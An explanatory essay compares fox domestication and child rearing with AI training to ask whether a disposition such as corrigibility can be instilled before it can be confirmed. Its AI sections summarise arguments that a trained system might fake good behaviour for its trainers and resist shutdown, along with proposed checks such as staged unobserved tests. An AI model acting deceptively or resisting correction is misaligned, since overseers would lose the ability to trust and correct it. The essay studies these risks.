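# What animal breeding and child rearing show about instilling a disposition without reading it

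## The question: can a disposition be easier to instil than to confirm?

Animal breeders change how animals behave by choosing which of them reproduce. In the best-known modern case, researchers at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk set out in 1959 to domesticate the silver fox, a colour variant of the red fox farmed for its fur. They removed fearful and aggressive foxes from the breeding stock and bred from those that behaved in the friendliest way towards people. Foxes from the resulting line seek out human contact and play with people much as puppies do, according to a genetic study of the population, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*. The breeders chose foxes by how they behaved when a person came up to the cage, but could not see what the foxes felt. A fox that approaches may like people, or it may merely lack the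 fear that keeps other foxes at the back.

Parents cannot inspect a child's motives directly either. They watch what the child does, correct some of it, and mostly end up with a decent adult. Some writers on artificial intelligence find this encouraging. Developers now train AI systems to be honest and to accept correction, but understand only fragments of what goes on inside them. If breeders and parents managed without looking inside, perhaps developers can too, and perhaps they can succeed before anyone can check that they have.

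### Instilling and confirming

A disposition, such as tameness or honesty, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Instilling one means producing it through selection, upbringing or training. Confirming one means establishing that a particular individual, breeding line or model has it, and that it holds in situations not yet seen.

Most of the difficulty of confirming a disposition comes from that final clause. Suppose a breeder has watched a fox take food calmly from a hand fifty times. She has learned a good deal about how this fox behaves with that sort of hand in that cage. But the fifty trials are evidence about how it would behave in a kitchen with a screaming toddler only to the extent that the kitchen resembles the cage in the ways that affect whether a fox stays calm.

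If nobody has confirmed a disposition, how can anyone say that the breeder instilled it? The answer depends on when they say it and whether they mean a line or a single animal. Once a line has lived among people for many generations, its record is good evidence that the line is tame. The breeder did not have that record when she chose the first pairs, and a buyer who picks up one cub does not have it for that cub. So the claim that a disposition is easier to instil than to confirm is definite only if we say what we want to confirm it in, and by when. A developer who must decide this month whether to release a new system is in the same position as the breeder at the start of the project, because the record that would settle the matter does not exist yet.

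### Three kinds of reading

"Without reading" also needs pinning down, because scientists have read the foxes in three quite different ways.

The breeders rated the foxes' outward behaviour in a set test, and a rating of this kind is a behavioural score. *Human Social Evolution* reports that most of the original foxes reacted to human contact with aggression, fear or both, while a few explored the experimenter's gloved hand, and that the breeders chose about the tamest tenth of each generation as parents.

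The tame foxes had much less cortisol, a stress hormone, in their blood than unselected foxes, and their adrenal glands reacted less strongly, according to the review *Being a Dog*. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* found a shift in the activity of genes connected with heme, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin. This genetic difference is real but rather puzzling, since on its own it does little to explain why a fox would walk up to a stranger.

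Such an explanation would describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour, but biologists have not agreed on one, or even on what tameness is. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* collects definitions that range from reduced fear of humans to a weaker response to stress of any kind. Proposed causes include altered stress hormones, a smaller limbic system (a group of brain regions involved in emotion), and changes in oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. The zoologist Hemmer made an older proposal, that domestic animals perceive less of their surroundings, partly because their hearing and eyesight are poorer. If he is right about some animal, it is calm because it perceives less, but a gloved-hand test could give it the same score as an animal that likes people.

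Fox breeders scored behaviour in every generation, and their method depends on those scores. So the claim that they made foxes tame without reading them can only mean that they neither measured the foxes' bodies nor understood the mechanism.

### Why a score can be enough

Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. *Evolution of the Dog-HUMAN Bond*, a Purdue University resource page for dog-breeding kennels, attributes nearly 40% of the variation in dogs' early social skills, such as interest in human faces, to genetic factors. This figure describes differences among puppies, not how much of any one puppy's sociability comes from its genes. It would fall if breeders reared the same puppies under more varied conditions.

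Heritability enters the breeder's equation, which predicts how far one round of selection will move a population:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the distance between the average score of the chosen parents and the average of the population they came from. R, the response to selection, is the distance between the average of their offspring and that same population average. (Strictly, h² here counts only the genetic effects that add up and so pass predictably from parent to offspring. It leaves out effects that depend on a particular combination of genes.)

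Suppose a population of foxes averages 3 on a ten-point scale of friendliness, and the breeder keeps a group of parents that averages 6. Then S is 3. If h² is 0.4, a value borrowed from the dogs for illustration, R is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the next generation averages 4.2. The cubs average less than their parents because part of the parents' advantage came from an easy rearing or a good day at the test, which the cubs do not inherit. With the same pressure and heritability, the average would reach 5.4 in the following generation and 6.6 in the one after. In practice progress slows because selection removes some of the genetic differences and the scores bunch at the top of the scale.

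The equation has no term for a mechanism. A breeder needs a score, some heritable variation in it, and control over which animals mate, and the score need not be very good. In the simple case where each animal has one score, the correlation between that score and the animal's additive genetic value is the square root of h². With h² at 0.4 this is about 0.63. With h² at 0.1 it is about 0.32, which makes the score a poor guide to what any single fox will pass on. But the same selection still moves the average by 0.3 points a generation, or 3 points in ten generations if nothing else changes, because chance differences in rearing and testing largely average out over many animals.

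In that sense, instilling a disposition can reasonably be called easier than confirming it. But R is a change in the score, and any heritable quality that raises the score will spread, whether or not the breeder had it in mind. If foxes with dull senses tolerate a gloved hand better than others, selection on the gloved-hand test will favour dull senses.

### Gradient training

AI developers use gradient training, which is breeding only in a loose sense. A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, the calculation takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the text that actually came next and computes an error. It then computes the gradient, a list of the rates at which the error would change if each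 parameter alone grew slightly. Finally, it moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with fresh text. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts y as w times x. With w = 1 and x = 2, the prediction is 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16 and the gradient is −16, so w should go up. Subtracting 0.05 times the gradient raises w to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6, which reduces the squared error to 5.76. Large models undergo the same operation on billions or trillions of parameters at once. Later in training, a reward often replaces the error. The model produces answers, people or another model rate them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more probable.

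Developers can train a model by gradient descent without knowing what a given parameter does, just as breeders can breed foxes without knowing what a given gene does. This is why *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a summary of the pessimists' case published by AI Frontiers, asks whether it matters that nobody can see into an AI's "mind", so long as developers can train it to behave as they want, before reporting an answer.

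### The analogy with natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, base their answer on a comparison with human evolution. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes two algorithms on each side of this comparison. An inner algorithm acts (a trained program that plays Pac-Man, or a human brain), and an outer algorithm edits it over time (gradient training, or natural selection).

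Natural selection shaped human brains by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on copies of one's genes, including copies carried by relatives. Yet people want sex, status, tasty food, friends and children rather than fitness itself. These things went along with fitness in the conditions where the wants evolved. In *A lot of people want kids*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that would replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing the child's personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which suggests that parents care about their children and hardly at all about DNA.

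Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI, had already argued that training an AI hard on an exact standard need not produce a system that pursues that standard once conditions change. He also argues that this gap should open as a system grows more capable, because failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that agrees with the intended one in every case the trainers test and departs from it elsewhere. In his account, humans therefore became able to reach the Moon while drifting away from genetic fitness, and most of the drift came late and fast, with technology such as contraception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the resulting worry that training may leave an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that merely happened to earn high ratings. Carlsmith thinks the concern has force but finds it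 less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability.

Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that current training methods give developers no general way to instil a chosen inner property in a system or to check afterwards whether the system has it. Without a way to check, instilling the property is also harder, because a system with the wrong goals could deliberately produce the behaviour its trainers hope to see.

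### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), has responded to the analogy to evolution more than once. In an earlier exchange, he conceded that evolution shows that the problem exists, but doubted that it shows how hard the problem is, since evolution involved no effort to prevent such failures. He also argued that the task is probably much easier than evolving a species to care about some precise goal. He thought training an AI to be corrigible (disposed to accept correction and control from people) was much closer to breeding an animal for docility. He saw a reasonable chance that such breeding would simply work, even with breeders' existing basic methods and even for creatures more intelligent than people.

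Some evidence from animals fits his distinction. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes from comparisons of farm animals with their ancestors that domestication mostly changes how readily an animal reacts and leaves its basic motives in place. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestor of the chicken, for reduced fear of humans, the birds grew calmer and explored less but remained as keen to perch and bathe in dust. If breeding for docility largely means weakening a reaction the animal already has, it requires much less than breeding for a new and exact goal. Corrigibility in an AI may not be like that. Yudkowsky thinks it is nearly the reverse, since an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

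Christiano returned to the subject in a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, calling natural selection a relatively weak analogy for machine learning, chiefly because developers can deliberately shape the training. He wrote that animal breeding would be a better analogy, and that it suggests a different and much more tentative conclusion. He thought humans actively bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely be corrigible and friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the currently friendly humans did the breeding carefully and continuously, it might plausibly keep working until abilities were very far beyond today's.

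Others have also compared AI development to breeding. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes it as a kind of domestication, in which foresighted people select for traits they want, possibly including docility and obedience. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* calls dogs a "somewhat reassuring case study", but raises a concern about what a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would do to the rest of us in its search for ideal owners. The comparison also has critics, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that gradient training differs from natural selection in ways that make honest friendliness less likely to emerge.

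Christiano claims that breeding for docility might work, but he does not claim that it would be easier than checking whether it had worked, or recommend skipping the check. In the earlier exchange, his list of things that developers would do and evolution never did includes training on cases where the intended goal and its alternatives diverge, staging situations in which the system seems to be unobserved, and using simple techniques to find out what the system is thinking, which is a form of reading. Concluding that docility is easier to instil than to confirm would require further premises.

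### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in this form. Put together from its parts, it runs:

1. Breeders and parents have brought about lasting dispositions in animals and children by responding to outward conduct, without measuring bodies or understanding the mechanism.
2. Those dispositions mostly hold in situations that the breeder or parent never tested.
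3. At the time, nobody could have confirmed of a particular animal or child that the disposition would hold in those situations, or could have done so only with much more effort than it took to instil it.
4. Gradient training resembles breeding or upbringing in whatever respects make the first two premises true.
5. The disposition that developers want in an AI is more like docility than like a precise and complicated goal.
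6. Therefore developers may be able to instil a good disposition in an AI before they are able to confirm it.

The first three premises are claims about animals and children, so evidence about foxes, dogs and families can support or refute them without any mention of AI. Christiano does not supply the third, and an easy test with good predictive validity (one whose results forecast later behaviour outside the test) would overturn it for the trait in question. The argument depends most on the fourth, but the phrase "whatever respects" does not specify which similarities matter. Breeding may work because the animals start out as social mammals with a fear response that can be reduced. If so, the resemblance would have to extend to the starting material as well as the procedure.

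Even if the argument is sound and a lack of confirmation does not prove failure, it does not follow that a developer may go ahead without confirmation. That decision depends more on how much harm a mistake would do than on how likely a mistake is. A kennel that sells a hundred dogs and hears of two bites can change its pairings the next year. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that training has to take place where failure is harmless, while the disposition has to hold where a single failure could kill everyone, leaving no chance to correct the training.

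## Breeding tame foxes from a score of outward behaviour

Dmitri Belyaev, the geneticist who began the Novosibirsk experiment, wanted to explain a pattern Darwin had noticed. Very different domestic animals tend to have patchy coats, floppy ears, curled tails and long breeding seasons, even though people have kept them for purposes as different as transport, food and protection. Belyaev guessed that every domestic species had first been selected for a single quality, calm and friendly behaviour towards people, and that the other traits came with it. To test this, he needed an undomesticated species and a way of choosing parents by behaviour alone.

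Belyaev started in 1959 with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia, according to Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*. Another paper from this line of research, *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes*, dates the start to 1958. Lyudmila Trut joined Belyaev straight from university and led the work for some six decades, so much of what is known about the experiment rests on her accounts. She writes that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes, because fur farmers had been caging and breeding foxes since the beginning of the twentieth century.

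### How the breeders scored a fox

In the early years, Trut wore gloves two inches thick to test the foxes. She recalls in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017) that she walked up to each cage, stood beside it, opened the door and put a stick inside, and gave the calmest foxes the highest scores. Most of the foxes attacked or cowered at the back. A few watched and did nothing, and Trut bred from those. The calm foxes of the first few generations seemed to her to tolerate people without enjoying their company, which is about what one would expect from choosing animals because they didn't react.

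The procedure she described in 1999 was more demanding. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it. Each pup took the test twice, once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure with other pups, where it could make contact with either the person or another pup. The experimenters repeated the test monthly until the pups were six or seven months old.

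At seven or eight months, when foxes reach sexual maturity, the breeders sorted them into classes. Class III foxes fled, or bit when someone stroked or handled them. Trut says even these were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes, since they would take food from a hand. Class II foxes allowed petting but showed no friendliness in return, while Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked the experimenters as dogs do, so the breeders added Class IE, the "domesticated elite", for them.

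Only the best scorers became parents. Before 1999, the breeders let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females reproduce. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) gives a single figure, the tamest 10% of each generation. The two accounts nearly agree, because 5% of males and 20% of females come to 12.5% of all foxes if the sexes are equally common.

The breeders also did not train the foxes, because a fox that had learned to behave well for food could score high without having any inherited tameness to pass on to its cubs. Pups stayed with their mothers until they were six to eight weeks old, then shared a cage with their litter mates, and from three months lived alone, with only brief, timed contact with people. This minimized learning but could not eliminate it, since a person brought the foxes food at each monthly test.

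### How far the score should have moved

The breeder's equation predicts how much the foxes should change under selection, which can be compared with the results. Using crossbreeding, fostering and embryo transfers, Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes reacted to an experimenter. That figure can serve as the heritability, h². The selection differential, S, depends on how selective the breeders were.

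Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the breeders keep the top fraction p. The average of the chosen animals then lies i standard deviations above the average of the whole population, where

i = φ(z) / p

Here z is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the average, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For the top 5% of males, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so i is 2.06. For the top 20% of females, z is 0.842 and φ(z) is 0.280, so i is 1.40. A cub takes half its genes from each parent, so the breeder averages the two figures, which gives 1.73. The expected response is then

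R = 0.35 × 1.73 ≈ 0.61 standard deviations per generation

Ten rounds at that pace would put the average fox about six standard deviations above the founders' average, a level that roughly one unselected fox in a billion would reach.

This forecast treats the 35% as additive heritability, the share of variation that parents pass on predictably, although Trut's figure may include other genetic effects. It takes a heritability that her group estimated for defensive reactions in the early 1960s and applies it to the mixture of calm and friendliness that the breeders selected for later. It uses breeding shares from the 1990s for the whole period. It also assumes that the breeders always mated the highest scorers and that selection never reduced the variation it acted on.

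Even a much weaker version of the forecast explains how licking and whimpering could appear in the sixth generation, when the breeders first needed an elite class. About 2% of that generation's pups were elite, which places the elite threshold about two standard deviations above the generation's average. If the average had risen at only half the predicted pace, or 1.8 standard deviations in six rounds, the threshold would be about 3.85 standard deviations above the founders' average. Roughly one unselected fox in 17,000 would cross it, and Belyaev started with 130. Genetic differences that the founders already carried could therefore have produced behaviour that none of them showed, without a new mutation.

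### Why the elite share levelled off

Trut's two accounts together give the share of elite foxes at several dates. The last column below gives the distance from the average fox up to the elite line, calculated from each share on the simplifying assumption that the bell curve kept its shape and the line did not move. A negative number means the average fox had crossed the line.

| Generation | Elite share | Average fox to elite line (standard deviations) |
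|---|---|---|
| 6th | 2% | 2.05 |
| 10th | 18% | 0.92 |
| 20th | 35% | 0.39 |
| 30th to 35th (1999) | 70 to 80% | −0.52 to −0.84 |
| 2017 | about 70% | −0.52 |

(Trut puts the 2017 foxes at 58 generations. That is more than eighteen yearly breeding seasons could add to 35, so the later count probably equates generations with years.)

The average moved about 0.28 standard deviations per generation between the sixth and tenth generations, roughly half the forecast. Over the next ten generations it moved only about 0.05 per generation. The pace then picked up slightly. After 1999 the share stopped rising, but it may not have fallen, since 70% is within the range Trut gave for that year.

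Part of the shortfall probably arose because the breeders tried to avoid inbreeding. They sometimes had to pass over a high scorer because it was too closely related to the available mates, and Trut says they also brought in foxes from commercial farms. Each cross with one of these foxes would pull the average back towards that of ordinary farm foxes. But *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the tame population as a closed line. The two accounts may refer to different periods.

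The plateau also has an arithmetical cause. Once 75% of foxes are in the top class, the class no longer separates the best from the good. If the breeders chose parents at random from within it, i would drop from 1.73 to about 0.42, and the expected gain from 0.61 to 0.15 standard deviations. They could recover some of the difference by ranking the elite foxes on their monthly tests, but only if those tests still distinguished one elite fox from another. On this explanation, the foxes could still have become tamer, but the breeders could no longer use the scores to pick out the tamest parents.

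Or the foxes may really have run out of useful variation. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* reports little behavioural variation from 1985 onwards. That is hard to reconcile with the rough doubling of the elite share between the twentieth generation and 1999, unless most foxes were by then so close to the elite threshold that small improvements took many of them past it. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* found that the tame line kept considerable genetic diversity, but this diversity may not extend to the genes that affect tameness.

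A lack of money may also have mattered. The institute had 700 foxes in its breeding herd in 1996, but during the Russian economic crisis it could not feed them or pay its staff, so it cut the herd to 100. A small herd gives breeders fewer high scorers to choose from and loses genetic variants by chance. The elite shares alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Ruling out the mothers and the cages

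A tame vixen's pups might be tame because of her example or her calmer pregnancy rather than her genes. Belyaev and Trut tested this by swapping newborn pups between tame and non-tame mothers and by transferring embryos.

Each embryo transfer used one tame vixen and one from a second experimental line, which the institute had bred for aggression. Both were about a week pregnant. A fox's uterus has two branches, and each held embryos. Trut opened both animals' abdomens under anaesthetic and replaced the embryos in one branch of the recipient's uterus with those from one branch of the donor's. Each recipient therefore carried both her own cubs and another vixen's, and Trut could tell them apart at birth by coat colours she had predicted from the parents.

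The cubs behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut remembers one aggressive vixen whose transplanted cubs could barely walk but rushed to the cage door wagging their tails whenever someone stood there. The vixen growled at them, took them by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own cubs, which she had also carried and nursed, growled at people and ran back to the nest by themselves.

Raising both kinds in a single litter is a strong design, because it holds the pregnancy, the mother and the cage constant at once. It does have a weakness that Trut does not discuss. The coat colours that identified the cubs were visible to whoever was recording their behaviour, so the observers could have known which cubs ought to be friendly. With differences as large as the ones she describes, that probably matters little. (Her 1999 article seems to place the fostering and transfer studies in the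 early 1960s, and the University of Illinois places them in the 1970s. The later date fits better if the transfers used aggressive foxes, since *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* dates that line to 1970.)

The aggressive line is a useful control. Farmers usually get rid of very aggressive foxes, so the institute bred them deliberately to keep the behaviour available for study. It chose parents by how close a person could come before a caged fox turned hostile, and by how violent the fox's response was. Both lines lived in cages on the same farm, yet their behaviour diverged, so captivity itself cannot have made the tame foxes tame. When researchers later crossed the two lines and bred from the offspring, tame and aggressive behaviour separated again among the descendants, as expected if the difference is inherited.

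The institute bred only one tame line, and a single line can change by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the tameness itself, because the foxes moved in the direction of selection for dozens of generations, but the standard safeguard is to breed several lines at once. The recent paper *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut* did this with mice. It compared two unselected lines with two lines selected for the time they spent touching a human hand. At the 27th generation, in tests of 80 mice, both selected lines kept up contact for longer than their controls.

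Researchers outside the institute have also tested the foxes. The review *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison by Harri and colleagues of foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations, ordinary Finnish farm foxes, and hybrids of the two. The selected foxes were less fearful than the farm foxes, fed more willingly in front of a person, and had less cortisol in their blood both before and after being caught and restrained. The hybrids fell between the other two groups. The groups were small, with at most 19 animals, but this order is what a difference spread over many genes would produce.

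Upbringing still matters. If genes account for 35% of the variation in defensive reactions among farm foxes, other factors account for the remaining 65%. Trut expected the tame foxes to fulfil their doglike potential only through close contact with people, which almost none of them had.

### Outside the cage

The breeders scored how foxes behaved towards a visitor at a cage or in an enclosure. A prospective owner would want to know whether the same foxes would behave well elsewhere, but the evidence on this is mostly anecdotal.

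In March 1974, Trut moved into a small house on the farm with Pushinka, a pregnant one-year-old elite vixen. In the first days Pushinka raced about, alternated between being frantic and affectionate, and refused food until Trut shared her own cheese and apple. She settled down after a week or so, and when she gave birth she carried a newborn pup over and laid it at Trut's feet. One evening in July, Trut was reading on a bench outside with Pushinka at her feet when she heard footsteps in the distance. Pushinka, who had never been aggressive to anyone, ran at the stranger, a night guard on his round, and barked like a guard dog. She stopped once Trut began talking to him calmly.

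Trut took this as decisive evidence of doglike loyalty, and she may be right. The fox also had the best possible score, and nothing in her scores gave reason to expect that she would act this way toward a stranger. Trut never saw her do it again. Both readings can be true, since a fox can be loyal to one person and hostile to another, and the hand test measured neither loyalty nor hostility.

Other reports make it credible that the tameness extends beyond the test. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time and all of them came back, though Trut adds that they probably could not have survived in the wild, so hunger may explain their return as well as attachment does. She and other researchers also raised several pups in laboratories or as pets and found them good-tempered, "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". These reports cover only a handful of animals, described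 by people who had bred them, and do not show how often the tameness fails.

### What researchers later found inside the foxes

The breeders had produced elite pups by the mid-1960s. Researchers learned most of what is known about the pups' bodies later, and the breeders did not use it to choose parents.

Corticosteroids are hormones, including cortisol, that help an animal respond to stress. After 12 generations of selection, the tame foxes' resting blood levels of these hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, the levels had halved again. Trut's group also found more serotonin in the tame foxes' brains, along with more of its main breakdown product and of the key enzyme that makes it. Researchers think serotonin inhibits aggression. Dugatkin writes that the rise produced "happier" animals, and he is right to put the word in quotation marks,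 because serotonin levels are weak evidence of how a fox feels.

The timing of fear may be the most informative early finding. Ordinary farm fox pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at about six weeks, and pups from the tame line at nine weeks or later. The tame pups also respond to sounds two days earlier and open their eyes a day earlier. Young canids form social bonds most easily after they begin to explore and before they become fearful, so the tame pups have several extra weeks to get used to people. Foxes with tamer ancestry became fearful later, and the sharp rise in corticosteroids that normally occurs between two and four months of age also came later.

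If the selection worked this way, the breeders were partly choosing foxes that had longer to learn that people are harmless, though they did not know it at the time. Such a disposition would also depend on the pup meeting people during those weeks, and every pup on the farm did because it had to take the test.

Work on genes began much later. In 2007, *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* compared gene activity in the brains of selected and unselected foxes and found only small differences. In 2011, *Sequence comparison of prefrontal cortical brain transcriptome* examined one tame and one aggressive fox. In 2015, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* examined roughly 48,000 single-letter DNA differences in 20 tame and 20 aggressive foxes, and found 68 at which the lines differed significantly. Three of the 68 were in a stretch of chromosome 14 that earlier crosses had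 linked to behaviour.

Dugatkin summarises two larger studies from 2018. Wang and colleagues found more than a hundred genes whose activity in the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain) differed between tame and aggressive foxes, some of them connected with serotonin. Kukekova and colleagues assembled the fox genome and found a notable region on chromosome 15 containing SorCS, a gene involved in how connections between brain cells change with learning. In 2017, Trut had stressed chromosome 12. Alexandrovich, Antonov and colleagues (2023) studied the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, in *The expression profile of genes associated with behavior, stress, and adult neurogenesis*. More than sixty years after the first selection, researchers had a long list of genes and regions on several chromosomes, but no agreed account of how any of them makes a fox walk up to a person.

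These studies do little to show whether any of the measurements could pick out a tame fox better than the hand test does. The measurements could identify which line an animal came from, but so could its pedigree. The harder task is to rank foxes within a line, and the studies mostly compared groups. They came closest to examining individual differences in crosses between the lines. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* scored 536 second-generation offspring from video on 98 behavioural traits and looked for stretches of DNA associated with the scores. Because this design judges DNA against behaviour, a marker developed this way can at best agree with the behavioural score.

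Even a perfect genetic test would be limited as a predictor of a fox's behaviour. With h² at 0.35, a complete measure of the fox's additive genes would correlate with its score at √0.35, or about 0.59, and would leave 65% of the variation in scores unexplained. Such a test might predict the tameness of a fox's cubs better than the hand test does, but watching a fox is hard to improve on as a way to predict its own behaviour.

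A hormone reading reflects rearing as well as genes, so it avoids this limit. *Salivary Cortisol as a Stress Biomarker in Red Foxes (Vulpes vulpes)*, a recent Italian pilot study, scored captive foxes during handling on a five-point scale based on Belyaev's work and compared the scores with cortisol in their saliva. But it included only 12 foxes, and it was about stress. To show that a hormone was the better guide, someone would have to measure hormone levels and score behaviour in many young foxes, then see which better predicted how they later behaved in places the breeders had never tried.

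### The dispute over the founders

The experiment became as famous for its by-products as for its tame foxes. Starting in the eighth to tenth generations, Trut's group noticed foxes with white patches, then floppy ears and rolled tails, and later shorter legs and tails. Biologists call the supposed set of such traits the domestication syndrome, and widely cited the foxes as proof that selecting for tameness alone produces it.

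Raymond Coppinger, a biologist who studied the evolution of dogs, began to doubt this after visiting a fox museum on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada in 2015, according to the news report *Why Are These Foxes Tame?*. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019), which lists him as a posthumous co-author, sets out the case. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton opened a fox farm on the island in 1887. They bred for particular coats, and experts at the time observed that docile foxes were more fertile. A photograph from 1922 shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, holding a silver fox in his arms. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia.

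Genetic evidence supports the Canadian origin. Lord and colleagues cite a study of 24 foxes from the experiment, all of which carried maternal lineages found in Canadian foxes. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024) looked at 369 foxes from ten farm populations in North America and Eurasia. They found only North American maternal lineages, mostly consistent with an origin in eastern Canada.

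If the founders came from decades of farm breeding, and some already tolerated or liked people, then Belyaev was sorting and concentrating existing variation, which helps explain how quickly the foxes changed. Popular accounts instead describe wild foxes turning into pets within ten generations, and even Dugatkin writes of "what amounted to a population of wild foxes". Ten generations would be quick for evolution in the wild, but it is unremarkable for a breeder selecting on a heritable score. Lord and colleagues point out that dog breeders who begin with suitable animals have changed a behavioural trait in as few as three generations, and the arithmetic given earlier is consistent with this.

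Lord and colleagues' argument about the by-products is more damaging. They would attribute a trait to selection for tameness only if it meets three conditions: it appears or spreads when the selection starts, it is more common in selected animals than in unselected ones, and, within the selected population, tamer animals are more likely to have it. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected, and curled tails in 9% and 1%, but ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age were almost equally rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. White patches and floppy ears had also appeared on the Canadian farms long before Belyaev's experiment. Lord and colleagues found no data showing that the tamer foxes within the tame line had any of these traits more often.

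Their alternative explanation is that the traits became common by chance, as can happen to any gene in a small population. The stock had been through at least three bottlenecks: when the island farmers founded their herds, when a few dozen pairs went to Russia, and when Belyaev picked his 130. Trut had answered a related objection in 1999, arguing that a novel trait had at most a 7% chance of having come from inbreeding, and that some of the genes were dominant, so no founder could have carried them unseen. Her answer addresses hidden recessive genes, but it does not rule out a visible trait, already present on the farms, becoming common by luck. Lord and colleagues add that the breeders knew which traits Darwin had listed and could see them while scoring, so they might have given a spotted fox a slightly more favourable score.

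Trut's group quickly replied with a letter defending the experiment, as did Melinda Zeder of the Smithsonian Institution, whose letter was titled *Straw Foxes* (2020). According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, her central point is that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot be evidence that the syndrome does not exist. This is logically correct. If life on the Canadian farms had already favoured docile foxes, Belyaev's hypothesis would predict spots and floppy ears there. But this defence means that the crucial selection took place in a commercial business that kept no behavioural scores rather than in a controlled experiment, so the experiment cannot show what caused the spots.

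Wright and colleagues objected to Lord and colleagues' definition of domestication syndrome, which counted a trait only if selection for tameness caused it through shared or neighbouring genes. Wright's group thought this excluded most of the evidence. They proposed defining the syndrome as changes that domestic animals share, and named behaviour, body size, brain size and colour. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the comparisons still fail, because researchers often lack a proper wild ancestor to compare with. One study of brain size, for example, compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to be feral descendants of early domestic ones. They accepted only tameness as common to all domestic animals, because it is part of what people mean by "domestic". They also replied to Zeder and to Trut's group in *Reply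 to Zeder and Trut et al.: An Attractive Hypothesis in Need of Evidence* (2020).

### The neural crest hypothesis

Among those who accept that the syndrome exists, the most popular explanation involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo. These cells migrate through the body and give rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull and jaw, much of the peripheral nervous system, and the part of the adrenal gland that releases adrenaline. Wilkins and colleagues suggested in 2014 that selection for tameness favours animals with fewer or slower neural crest cells, because their smaller adrenal glands and weaker stress reactions make them calmer. A shortage of the same cells elsewhere would leave white patches in the coat, soft cartilage in the ears and a shorter snout.

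In Belyaev's foxes, the gene behind the white facial marking, which he named Star, delays the migration of the cells that become pigment cells by about two days. Trut suggests that the late cells may die, which would explain the white fur. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that foxes with the marking are any tamer, which the hypothesis also requires.

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, reject a single explanation for the shared traits. They argue that the traits vary too much between species, need not have a common genetic cause, and would be only weakly tied to the neural crest if they had one. Several studies have found signs of past selection on neural crest genes in dogs, cats, horses and other domestic animals, but so many tissues come from neural crest cells that selection for almost any trait might leave such signs. Wilkins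 and colleagues have said that the hypothesis fails if domestic animals have as many of these cells as their wild relatives. *Shared reproductive disruption* offers a rival account. Captivity ends competition between males for mates, changes the food supply, removes predators and puts mothers under stress, and these shared pressures may make domestic animals alike without a common biological mechanism.

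Most of this dispute does not affect the question of how people instil a disposition. It concerns the foxes' spots and ears, and how surprising the speed of change was. Lord and colleagues describe the experiment as a powerful study of behavioural genetics and accept that selected and unselected foxes have inherited differences in social development. Their criticism does not weaken the evidence from the transplanted cubs that ran to the cage door. It does change the description of the starting point, and two other species that Belyaev's institute worked with show why that matters.

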